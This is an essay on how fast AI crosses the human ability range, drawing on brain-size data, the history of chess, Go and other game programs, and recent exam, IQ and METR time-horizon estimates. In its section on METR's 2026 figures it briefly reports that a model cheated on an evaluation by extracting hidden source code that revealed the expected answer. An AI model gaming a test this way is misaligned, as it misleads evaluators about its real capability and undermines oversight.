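However, a shared design does not mean that AI can cross the human range with little effort. Two models can have the same architecture even though one took a thousand times as much computation to train. The extra computation counts as development effort, just as a new idea does, so the range can be wide even if crossing it requires no invention. People differ much less in brain size and learning time. Einstein's brain was not a thousand times larger than a village idiot's, and he did not have a thousand times as many years to learn.

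*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a forum essay, argues from the example of Einstein, who understood physics far better than other physics professors without needing three times as much training. The essay attributes his lead to small differences in the brain's "hyperparameters", the settings of a learning system that are fixed before it starts to learn. It concludes that either abilities cascade once a mind reaches about the level of genius, or small changes improve brains more than they improve transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. An AI with the right settings could then go from a professor's level of ability to Einstein's with little or no extra computation.

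A reader of the essay replied that evolution had little reason to make people good at abstract physics, so most people's brains may be poorly tuned for it and a few may be well tuned by luck. AI developers already tune their models for mathematics and abstract reasoning, so they have probably made most of the easy gains. This reader was not sure whether the tuning explanation was better than the essay's. A second reader offered some evidence for it. Von Neumann apparently envied Einstein's intuition for physics, while Einstein lacked von Neumann's skill in mathematics, as one would expect if their brains were tuned differently. But the second reader also noted that, if tuning is the explanation, somebody could still unexpectedly find a better way to tune AI.

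Einstein's achievements may also make his lead in ability look larger than it was. Another reader pointed out that whoever is slightly ahead of everyone else gets to make the discoveries that are still open, so a small lead can produce an extraordinary career.

The genetic evidence fits tuning reasonably well, but it counts against a single decisive setting. If thousands of variants each make a tiny difference, the most able people probably have many slightly favourable settings, and an engineer would have to find a comparable combination for a very different kind of machine. Training and experiment might find one, but we can't infer from Einstein's existence how long the search would take.

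### What a larger brain would be worth

Brain size is one difference between people that has a rough counterpart in AI models. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) used differences in brain size to estimate how much intelligence a brain would gain if it doubled in size.

The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10% of the average. On a logarithmic scale, each SD multiplies brain size by about 1.1, and it takes about seven such steps to double it:

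ln 2 / ln 1.1 ≈ 7

Grace took the correlation between brain size and intelligence to be about one third, which means that a person whose brain is one SD larger than average is on average a third of an SD more intelligent. If that relation held all the way up, doubling brain size, an increase of 7 SDs, would correspond to 7 × 1/3, or about 2.3 SDs of intelligence (35 IQ points). Grace rounded this to 2 SDs.

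Grace asked whether brains make better use of extra hardware than chess programs do. One standard deviation of chess performance is about 300 Elo points. If roughly half of the gain in intelligence carried over to chess, a doubled brain would play about 300 points better, whereas chess programs gain only 30 to 60 points from each doubling of hardware. An AI based on an understanding of human intelligence might therefore cross the human range faster than chess programs did, if hardware matters enough relative to software. Grace treated both conditions as open questions and called the correlations "problematic but nevertheless suggestive".

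Later studies have found a lower correlation. The first brain-scan study of healthy men, which was small, put it at 0.51. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24. When they repeated the analysis with many different choices of data and method, the results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. They also found that estimates had fallen over time and that selective reporting had probably inflated them somewhat. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a review, cites a correlation of 0.276 from a single UK Biobank sample of 18,426 people.

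The table repeats Grace's calculation with these figures. The last column shows how many doublings would cover five SDs, the distance from the median member of a large profession to the best.

| Correlation | Source | Gain per doubling | Doublings for 5 SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Pietschnig and colleagues, lowest | 0.7 SD | 7.1 |
| 0.24 | Pietschnig and colleagues, main estimate | 1.7 SD | 3.0 |
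| 0.276 | UK Biobank sample | 1.9 SD | 2.6 |
| 0.33 | Grace | 2.3 SD | 2.1 |
| 0.37 | Pietschnig and colleagues, highest | 2.6 SD | 1.9 |

To cover the distance, a brain would have to be about eight times the normal size on the main estimate and about 140 times on the lowest. Grace's comparison with chess programs holds up reasonably well. At a correlation of 0.24, the gain from a doubling falls from 300 Elo points to about 250, which is still at least four times the gain for chess programs.

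All of these figures depend on the assumption that the correlation measures the effect of size, but people with larger brains may also differ in other ways that affect intelligence. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* found 92 genes linked to both brain volume and intelligence, mostly involved in regulating cell growth. If such a gene enlarges the brain and also improves it in some other way, the correlation will overstate the effect of size. According to the review that cites the UK Biobank figure, men and women differ substantially in average brain size but very little, if at all, in average intelligence, so other features of the brain must be able to make up for size.

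Some of the link between brain size and intelligence is probably causal. The study *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* used inherited variants as a natural experiment and found that genes for a larger head in infancy are associated with better test performance later. Chou, Fiecas and colleagues (2025), in *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, applied the same method to the surface area of part of the prefrontal cortex and found a similar result. But the method gives the right answer only if the genes affect intelligence through size alone, and the shared growth genes make that doubtful.

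Even if the correlation were entirely causal, it would cover only the range of brain sizes that people have. A brain twice the normal size would be seven standard deviations above average. In a normal distribution, fewer than one person in 700 billion would have a brain that large, so nobody has tested one. The gains from size might shrink well before that point, or a larger brain might need a longer childhood to make use of its capacity. AI developers don't have to rely on such correlations, because they can train the same design at two sizes and compare the results.

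## How long machines took to cross the range in single skills

Machines have crossed the human range in several games and some kinds of image recognition. The dates of those crossings are more direct evidence of how long a crossing takes than anything we know about brains. AI Impacts published five case studies in October 2020, two years after a similar one on diagnosing eye disease. In all but one, the crossing took about twenty years or more.

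| Skill | Entered the human range | Reached the top | Years | Level at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | Rated above the best human |
| English draughts | About 1956, 1961 at the latest | 1994 | About 38, at least 33 | Close to the world champion |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 | Above the top-ranked player |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | 20 | High professional |
| ImageNet image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Above one trained person |
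| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996, just below expert level | 2016 | 20 | Level with eye doctors |

The case studies give 21 years for StarCraft and about ten for retinopathy, but in both cases their own dates are twenty years apart.

AI Impacts gave somewhat different figures in its earlier overview of the human range. Its figure for chess was about 40 years, partly because it started counting at an Elo rating of 1300 instead of 800. The dates came from a graph that apparently predates 1993, so the final part, in which programs pass the champion, was a projection. Draughts also took about 40 years, starting from a 1952 program that could challenge a respectable amateur. The figure for Go was about 25 years, but this covered only most of the range because no program had yet beaten the best players.

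### Dating the top

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the chess crossing to 2006, when the best program's rating passed the highest rating any person had achieved. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated that program, Rybka 1.2, at 2902. Garry Kasparov's best was 2851, and Magnus Carlsen later raised the human record to 2882. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same Swedish list but puts the crossing a year earlier, with Shredder 9. Many people would choose 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, but the weaker player can win a short match.

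In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) had to rely on match results. In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in three games. In October, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasons that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would have won more than half.

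In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994. Tinsley then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer, and Chinook took the title without winning a match against him. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) therefore treats Chinook as close to his level, so using 1994 as the end date gives the program slightly too much credit.

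AI had not fully crossed the human range in StarCraft by 2018. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) dates the end of the crossing to that year, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a professional who seems to have finished 13th in the 2018 championship circuit. AlphaStar's apparent skill also depends on whether it is allowed to give commands faster than a person can. The 1998 and 2018 dates come from different games, since the 1998 bots played the original StarCraft and AlphaStar played its sequel.

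ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses a version of the test in which a person or program makes five guesses about each picture and needs only one to be right. The top of its human range is the 5.1% error rate of one researcher who had learned many of the categories. A program got below that in 2015, with 4.5%. Hardly anyone practises this test, so nobody knows how well a talented person could do after years of training, and programs may have left the human range later than the table shows.

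Diabetic retinopathy is damage that high blood sugar does to the back of the eye. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with ophthalmologists on sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes a test catches, and specificity, the share of healthy eyes it clears. Fourteen ophthalmologists averaged 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The first program, in 1996, scored 88.4% and 83.5%, so it caught more disease than the doctors but raised more false alarms. In 2016 a Google program scored 97.5% and 93.4%, matching the eight ophthalmologists in the same comparison.

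A program that outperforms experts on one set of images may not outperform them in a clinic. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven programs on 311,604 images from two US Veterans Affairs centres. The programs' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders.

### What counts as a beginner

The starting dates are less well supported than the end dates, partly because early programs seldom entered tournaments and so had no ratings. The chess date comes from an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which puts a machine at about 800 Elo in 1957. Another unsourced graph shows a program above 1000 Elo around 1950. For Go, Grace used informed guesses from David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, and from a Go wiki. Korzekwa based the StarCraft date on private conversations with people who write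 bots.

The length of the crossing depends greatly on how we define a beginner, though an error of a few years hardly matters over decades. The average rated chess player has a rating of about 1500. The Swedish list begins in 1984, when the best program was already rated 1631. If the crossing starts at the average player's level, we can be sure of only 22 of the 49 years, though programs may have reached that level some time before the list began.

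The Go figures vary for the same reason. *Superintelligence FAQ*, which *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* quotes, starts in 1997, when the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it a handicap of 11 stones. A program beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, under twenty years later. Grace starts at least ten years earlier than the FAQ. The two accounts are compatible, because a child who can give 11 stones to a program that beats beginners must be a good player. If we instead start with programs that had never beaten a professional in a fair game, the crossing took about six months, from September 2015 to March 2016.

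For ImageNet, AI Impacts asked five people to try the task. The worst got 74% of the pictures right, about the same as the best program of 2011. AlexNet became the first program to beat the median, 81%, in 2012. The best volunteer got 89%, which programs beat by 2014. The crossing took between one and four years, depending on which volunteer counts as the beginner. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later project on the same question, dates the crossing from 2013, when programs made about twice as many errors as humans, to 2017, when they made half as many. That is also four years, so the conclusion that this crossing was quick doesn't depend on the threshold.

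The same project also covers limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bets, in which programs took 18 years to go from better than average in 1997 to unbeatable in 2015. But unbeatable play is a higher standard than the best human play. Polaris, a program whose development began in 2007, was the first to beat a group of professionals by a statistically clear margin. If that win marks the top of the human range, programs took closer to ten years to get there from above-average play.

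Comparing a beginner with a champion also mixes up ability and practice. A reader of Grace's 2015 essay on crossing the human range gave an example with language models. Suppose a model trained on general text is trained further on British history, and its score on history questions rises sharply. That gain might have taken 20 years of AI progress, but those years would mostly measure the value of studying history. Similarly, the best chess players may owe most of their lead to training. If so, the range of general ability could be narrow even though the range in chess is wide.

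We could remove the effect of practice by asking how good each person would be after training hard. One rough guess for Go is that the unusually weak and the best would then be about ten handicap stones apart, and that doubling the size of a network like AlphaZero's adds about one stone of strength. If only model size improved, crossing even this narrower range would take about ten doublings, making the network about a thousand times larger and requiring a lot of computation.

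### Research time and training time

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that went from random moves to superhuman Go within a single training run. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It began with only the rules, while earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned partly from human experts' games.

AlphaGo Zero improves by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and produces suggested moves and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses those suggestions to look further ahead, so the move it selects is usually better than the network's initial suggestion. Silver and colleagues explain that the network is then trained to predict both the moves the search selected and the winners of the games. The better network makes the search stronger, which provides better examples for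 the next round of training.

Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reports that AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had needed several months of training and far more hardware. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat that version 100 games to none. After 21 days it had also passed AlphaGo Master, the version that beat Ke Jie, and the run ended after 40 days. DeepMind (2017) gave approximate Elo ratings for the whole series, which aren't comparable with chess ratings.

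| Program | Approximate Elo in Go | Best-known opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1900 | Other programs and amateurs |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3100 | Fan Hui, a professional, in 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3700 | Lee Sedol, in 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4800 | Ke Jie, in 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Over 5000 | Earlier versions of AlphaGo |

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general version of the same method, which reached superhuman play within 24 hours in chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

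Thirty years is about 7,000 times as long as 36 hours, so the choice of which period to measure matters more than any disagreement about beginners. AlphaGo Zero's 36 hours don't shorten the crossing, because the dispute over transit time is about research time and AlphaGo had probably passed the best players before AlphaGo Zero existed. The 36 hours are short only in calendar time, because the machine was playing about 19 games a second. A person playing ten a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million games.

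AlphaGo Zero shows that a single method can take a program through the whole human range without a new idea for each level of skill. If developers found such a method for general ability before any AI had entered the range, one training run could take AI from below the least able adult to above the best expert. The field would then cross the range as quickly as that one program did. This was no longer possible in Go by 2017, because weaker programs had been in the range for decades. It is also impossible for general ability if today's language models are already in the range.

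### From parity to clear superiority

Elo ratings also let us estimate how long the best people stayed competitive after machines caught up. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, the weaker player's expected share of the points is:

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Chess programs drew level with the best humans in about 2006. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, which was 676 points above Magnus Carlsen's record and would give him an expected score of about 2% against it. With a gap of 400 points, the weaker player's expected score is about 9%. If the programs' rating rose evenly over those 14 years, their lead reached 400 points in about 2014, eight years after parity. This estimate is rough because chess programs earn their ratings mostly against each other.

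Chess programs improved at about the same rate before and after they passed the human champion. They gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year afterwards. The human record rose by 31 points in total between Kasparov and Carlsen, so the best players fell further behind the programs. AI Impacts suspects that part of the human rise came from studying computer play. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024) studies 2.8 million decisions by elite players and argues that AI has improved human chess.

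Ratings can hide a strong program's weaknesses. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* points out that long after Deep Blue's victory, people still handled parts of chess better than computers and could use strategies designed to confuse them. Teams of a person and a computer could beat either alone, so people stayed useful in chess for some time after they had stopped being the best players.

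In Go the interval was much shorter. In January 2016 an expert in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) still ranked Deep Blue above AlphaGo in absolute performance, because Deep Blue had beaten the best human. The same expert thought superhuman Go was within reach. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one that March. By early 2017 AlphaGo Master had won 60 online games against top players. It was rated about 1,100 points above the version that played Lee Sedol, a gap at which the stronger player loses about one game in 560. If the Lee Sedol match marks parity, the best human players went from being competitive to having almost no chance of winning in less than a year, at least in ordinary play.

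Draughts leaves machines less room to surpass the best players. In 2007 a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, and Geller (2007) reported in *Checkmate for checkers* that their program was unbeatable. But someone who plays as well as Tinsley might still draw against it repeatedly. A machine can therefore reach the limit of a skill without becoming much better than the best person.

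### From single skills to general ability

If general AI follows the pattern of chess and Go, it will take decades to cross the human range. But the sample is small, and AI Impacts warns that the cases it knows best are board games. People may also choose to compete at games because practice makes a large difference in them, which would make the human range in games unusually wide. Grace noted in 2015 that machines had crossed the range in years rather than decades in only a few clear cases, mostly easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic. ImageNet, where programs crossed the human range that same year, is also a narrow perceptual task.

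The crossings in the table aren't independent either. Four of them ended between 2015 and 2018, and in all four the program that reached the top used deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which spread quickly after AlexNet's success in 2012. They differ in length because they began at different times: before 1987 for Go, 1996 for retinopathy, 1998 for StarCraft and 2012 for ImageNet. So their lengths largely reflect how long people had worked with weaker methods before deep learning arrived. ImageNet, which took three years, is the only case where deep learning was used from the start. General AI could plausibly cross at a similar pace if developers already have the method that will take them to the top, but if they don't, the longer crossings in Go and StarCraft are better guides.

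Chess programs used older methods throughout, and much of their progress came from hardware. A reader of Alexander's essay explained that hardware helped slowly because early programs examined every sequence of moves to a certain depth. Each extra move multiplied the number of sequences, so exponential growth in computing power added depth only at a steady rate. If computing power doubled every 18 months, it doubled about 33 times in the 49 years chess programs took to cross the human range. At Grace's 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling, that would have added between 1,000 and 2,000 points. Programs gained about 2,100 in all, so hardware may account for between half and nearly all of the gain.

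AI developers now increase computation faster, because they spend more each year as well as buying better chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate annual growth of 1.5-fold for hardware and 2.5-fold for investment, which together amount to almost two doublings of computation a year. At that pace, 33 doublings would take about 17 years instead of 49. Grace allows that general ability may depend less on hardware than chess did and more on algorithms or training data. If so, the history of chess would be a poor guide to how fast general ability improves.

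Investment may have shortened the last part of the Go crossing too. Computer Go was a small field until DeepMind put a large team and a lot of computing power into it. In a small field, one company can multiply the effort many times over, and programs can then go from good amateur to champion in a year or two. Because so little effort went into Go in the earlier decades, their length is a poor measure of how wide the human range is. But general AI already attracts so much money that nobody could multiply the effort by the same factor, so such a sudden jump is less likely there.

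There is also no known general reason why a broad method should cross the range faster than a narrow one. Grace argues that if an AI combined many narrow skills, each improving gradually and at different times, its overall ability probably wouldn't improve much faster than the separate skills did. This is right if general ability means average performance across skills, but it may be wrong for work that requires all of them at once. Suppose AI crosses the human range in one skill between 2000 and 2030 and in another between 2029 and 2031. Its average performance across the two skills takes about thirty years to cross the range. But in a job that needs both skills, AI goes from below the least able worker in 2029 to above the best by 2031.

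## How fast general AI models are crossing the range

General ability has no scale like chess ratings, so researchers compare language models with people indirectly, by exam percentile, IQ score or the length of the tasks the models can finish. Most of the resulting estimates put recent progress at one to two standard deviations a year. At that pace, AI would go from matching the median member of a profession to matching the best in two and a half to five years. But the estimates depend on guesses about how people differ, and models have improved much faster in some kinds of work than in others.

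### From percentiles to standard deviations

A model's percentile is the share of people it outscores. If people's scores follow a bell curve, each percentile corresponds to a number of SDs above or below the average, and the gain from one model to the next is:

gain in SDs = *z*(later percentile) − *z*(earlier percentile)

Here *z* is the number of SDs at a given percentile.

A reader of Redwood Research's essay on effective compute estimated the rate of progress on a virology test that ranks models against human experts. GPT-4 Turbo scored at the 43rd percentile, 0.18 standard deviations (SDs) below the median expert. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored at the 94th, 1.55 SDs above the median. The reader converted this gain of 1.73 SDs into a rate of 0.9 SDs a year. That calculation dates GPT-4 Turbo to June 2023, but OpenAI announced it that November, which makes the rate about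 1.2. With either date, models overtook about half of the experts in under two years. At these rates, they would need another three or four years to reach five SDs above the median.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the essay, used the same method to compare GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on American admissions and school exams.

| Exam | Gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| SAT reading and mathematics (university entry) | 0.5 SD |
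| GRE quantitative (graduate school entry) | 1.0 SD |
| LSAT (law school entry) | 1.2 SD |
| GRE verbal | 1.4 SD |
| AP calculus (advanced school course) | 1.9 SD |

The average gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had between 10 and 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, which makes the gain between 0.8 and 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase in effective compute. The largest gain in the table is almost four times the smallest, even though every row compares the same two models. The SDs also come from different groups of people. LSAT takers have mostly been to university and probably differ less from one another than adults in general, so one SD among them is a smaller difference in ability.

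Greenblatt found a similar figure for three of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3. Each was about one SD better than the last at competitive programming and at AIME, a school mathematics competition. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much computation as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was probably about as large. Another reader objected that the tenfold increase covers only reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for solving problems correctly. If total computation grew by less than ten times, each tenfold increase in it produces more than one SD of improvement. Greenblatt expected the correction to be small, because most of the improvement on these problems came from reinforcement learning.

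OpenAI's models gained one standard deviation in about four months, between the releases of o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025. OpenAI reached that pace by increasing one kind of training tenfold within months, which no company can keep doing for long.

Greenblatt gave a more extreme example in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that during 2024 AI rose from roughly the 20th percentile to the top 50 individuals on Codeforces, a programming contest site. He took the top-50 ranking from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. If about 100,000 people compete there, an illustrative figure, that is a gain of about four standard deviations in little more than a year.

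The essay's guess of 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase is slightly higher than these comparisons suggest. Greenblatt later explained that the guess applies to a time when AI does nearly all AI research, and that his estimate for current models would probably be substantially lower. At one SD per tenfold increase and his figure of 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, AI would take a little over four years to get from the median professional to the best. AlphaGo Zero's training run suggests two to four SDs per tenfold increase, but he gave that less weight because Go programs in general crossed the human range more slowly.

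### IQ points

A 2026 forum essay gives a much higher estimate, in which a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points, or 3.3 SDs. On many modern IQ tests, the chance of answering a question correctly rises along an S-shaped curve as IQ increases. For a typical question, it goes from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. AI benchmark scores follow a similar curve as effective compute increases, typically going from 10% to 90% with about a tenfold increase. The estimate assumes that the two curves measure the same thing, and the author considers anything from 25 to 100 points plausible.

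At one order of magnitude a year, AI would then go from an IQ of 55 to 145, or from three standard deviations below average to three above, in a little under two years. The author's range of 25 to 100 IQ points per order of magnitude gives between eleven months and three and a half years.

The comparison has two weaknesses. One reader pointed out that people design benchmarks to keep models from reaching the top too soon, so the width of the AI curve partly reflects the designers' choices. The essay also compares whole benchmarks with single IQ questions. A benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, so a model needs more computation to go from 10% to 90% on the whole set than on any one question. Correcting for this would make each tenfold increase in computation worth more than 50 points.

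TrackingAI, a project by Maxim Lott, gives models IQ tests. On questions kept offline, which models are unlikely to have seen in training, scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 (better than about 25% of people) to about 125 in the first half of 2026 (better than about 95%). The essay puts the rate at 15 to 20 points a year, or 1 to 1.3 SDs, which is close to Greenblatt's figure and less than half of the essay's own guess. At that rate, AI would take four and a half to six years to go from 55 to 145.

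The essay treats TrackingAI's rate as a lower bound because an AI finds some test questions much easier than a person with the same score would, and others much harder. The AI's total score therefore rises slowly even when it is improving quickly on each question. This is a fair point about how fast AI learns any one thing. But the slower rate is the better guide to when AI will be able to do everything that a person with an IQ of 145 can do, because for that the hard questions count as much as the easy ones.

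### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times people on each task, fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time increases, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon for o3 was about 110 minutes. The measure describes how hard a task is for people, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do.

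The paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

To turn doublings into SDs, we need to know how much time horizons differ among people, which nobody has measured. When a reader asked for a conversion, Greenblatt said he would "wildly guess" that one doubling is worth about 0.7 SDs. The rate of progress is then:

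SDs per year = 0.7 × 12 / doubling time in months

A doubling time of seven months gives a gain of 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) a year, and a doubling time of four months gives 2.1. The table shows how long AI would take to cover the five SDs from the median member of a profession to the best.

| Doubling time | Period | SDs per year | Years for 5 SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
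| 135 days | Early to mid 2025 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 4 months | METR's chart before its November 2026 update | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The first row matches Greenblatt's estimate from effective compute, but both figures include his own guesses, so the match is weak confirmation. At 0.7 SDs per doubling, a gap of five SDs is about seven doublings, so the best member of a profession could handle tasks about 140 times as long as the median member. For example, if the median engineer could manage a one-week project, the best could manage one lasting nearly three years.

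Greenblatt doubted that the conversion meant much. He thought models were much worse than mediocre professionals at this kind of work, and had such different strengths that they were effectively outside the human range. If he was right, the doublings of 2025 were moving AI toward the range rather than through it.

METR's scale also leaves out the bottom of the human range. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its times on professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. Most adults could not do the longer tasks, however much time they had.

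### METR's figures for 2026

By May 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The 3.6-month doubling time comes second-hand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report that GPT-6 Astra, launched by OpenAI in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

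The two claims are at least consistent with the earlier data. Going from o3's 110 minutes to a 40-hour week takes about four and a half doublings. The two models came out almost 17 months apart, so each doubling took three and a half to four months. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

The doubling time is better established than the time horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow for their profession, a model's time horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, an error that large would shift the date AI reached a given level by about five months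 without changing the rate of progress. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time itself.

Cheating is another source of error. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The measured time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

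Progress inside the companies may also have become faster than public models show. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR report on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The report estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If that rate held, a four-year crossing would take about two years. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the increase is clear only when METR includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

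### Time horizons in real work

Data from inside AI companies show much shorter time horizons. OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

We can estimate a 50% time horizon from these figures by placing each success rate at the middle of its time band and drawing the kind of curve METR uses through the two points. This gives about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The estimate is crude because it rests on only two points. Even so, the October horizon is roughly a twentieth of GPT-6 Astra's estimated horizon of a working week on METR's tasks, though the rate of improvement is not very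 different.

The rate is much lower if we require reliable work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart predict. The same two-point curve also shows slow growth, with the 80% time horizon rising from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. Both values are well below the length of the shortest tasks in the data, so they are only a rough indication.

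Part of the gap comes from whom the AI is compared with. METR times people who are new to the project, as a new contractor would be, while OpenAI's researchers already know their own code. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. The OpenAI figures may understate progress, because researchers may give harder tasks to better models, which would lower the success rate.

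The OpenAI data are a useful test of the conversion into SDs. By Greenblatt's guess, the four and a half doublings from o3 to GPT-6 Astra equal about three SDs. If o3 had been level with the median professional, Astra would now rank among the best 2,000 or so of two million professionals. No engineer that good fails at more than half of the three-hour tasks in their own job. Either o3 started well below the median, as Greenblatt thought, or METR's doublings correspond to much smaller gains in real work than on METR's tasks.

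### Uneven profiles

An AI's success depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. An AI has an uneven profile if it is better than the best humans at some tasks and worse than ordinary people at others. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data, adds that OpenAI's staff credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They also think they are still better than AI at choosing what to research, though one of them doubted that this advantage would last long.

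Models tend to be strongest in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, because reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to reward success. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that AI progress had accelerated since 2024 on several measures, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

METR's November update included some of those tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results put AI below skilled people but not below the human range, since an adult with no training would presumably design no useful AI tests either.

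In mathematics, by contrast, AI took about two years to go from the level of a gifted child to work that no mathematician had managed, if a reported proof stands. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt passed on a colleague's estimate that models were about as good at short competition problems as the best eighth-graders, who are 13 or 14. In late November 2026, *AI #196*, a weekly newsletter, reported a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge. The same issue calls AIs "remarkably bad" at writing.

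Even on a single test, an AI's place in the human range can depend on the software supporting it. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar puzzle environments. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with supporting software that OpenAI's rivals cannot use, and 62.7% with the test's neutral software. In the higher-scoring run, it needed about half as many actions per level as people did. Which score is fairer depends on whether we count the supporting software as part of the AI.

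### Whether one scale can describe AI

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that because AI's abilities are uneven, it is a mistake to place it on a single scale from the least to the most able human. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so one reasonable weighting could put a model above most people and another equally reasonable one could put it below them.

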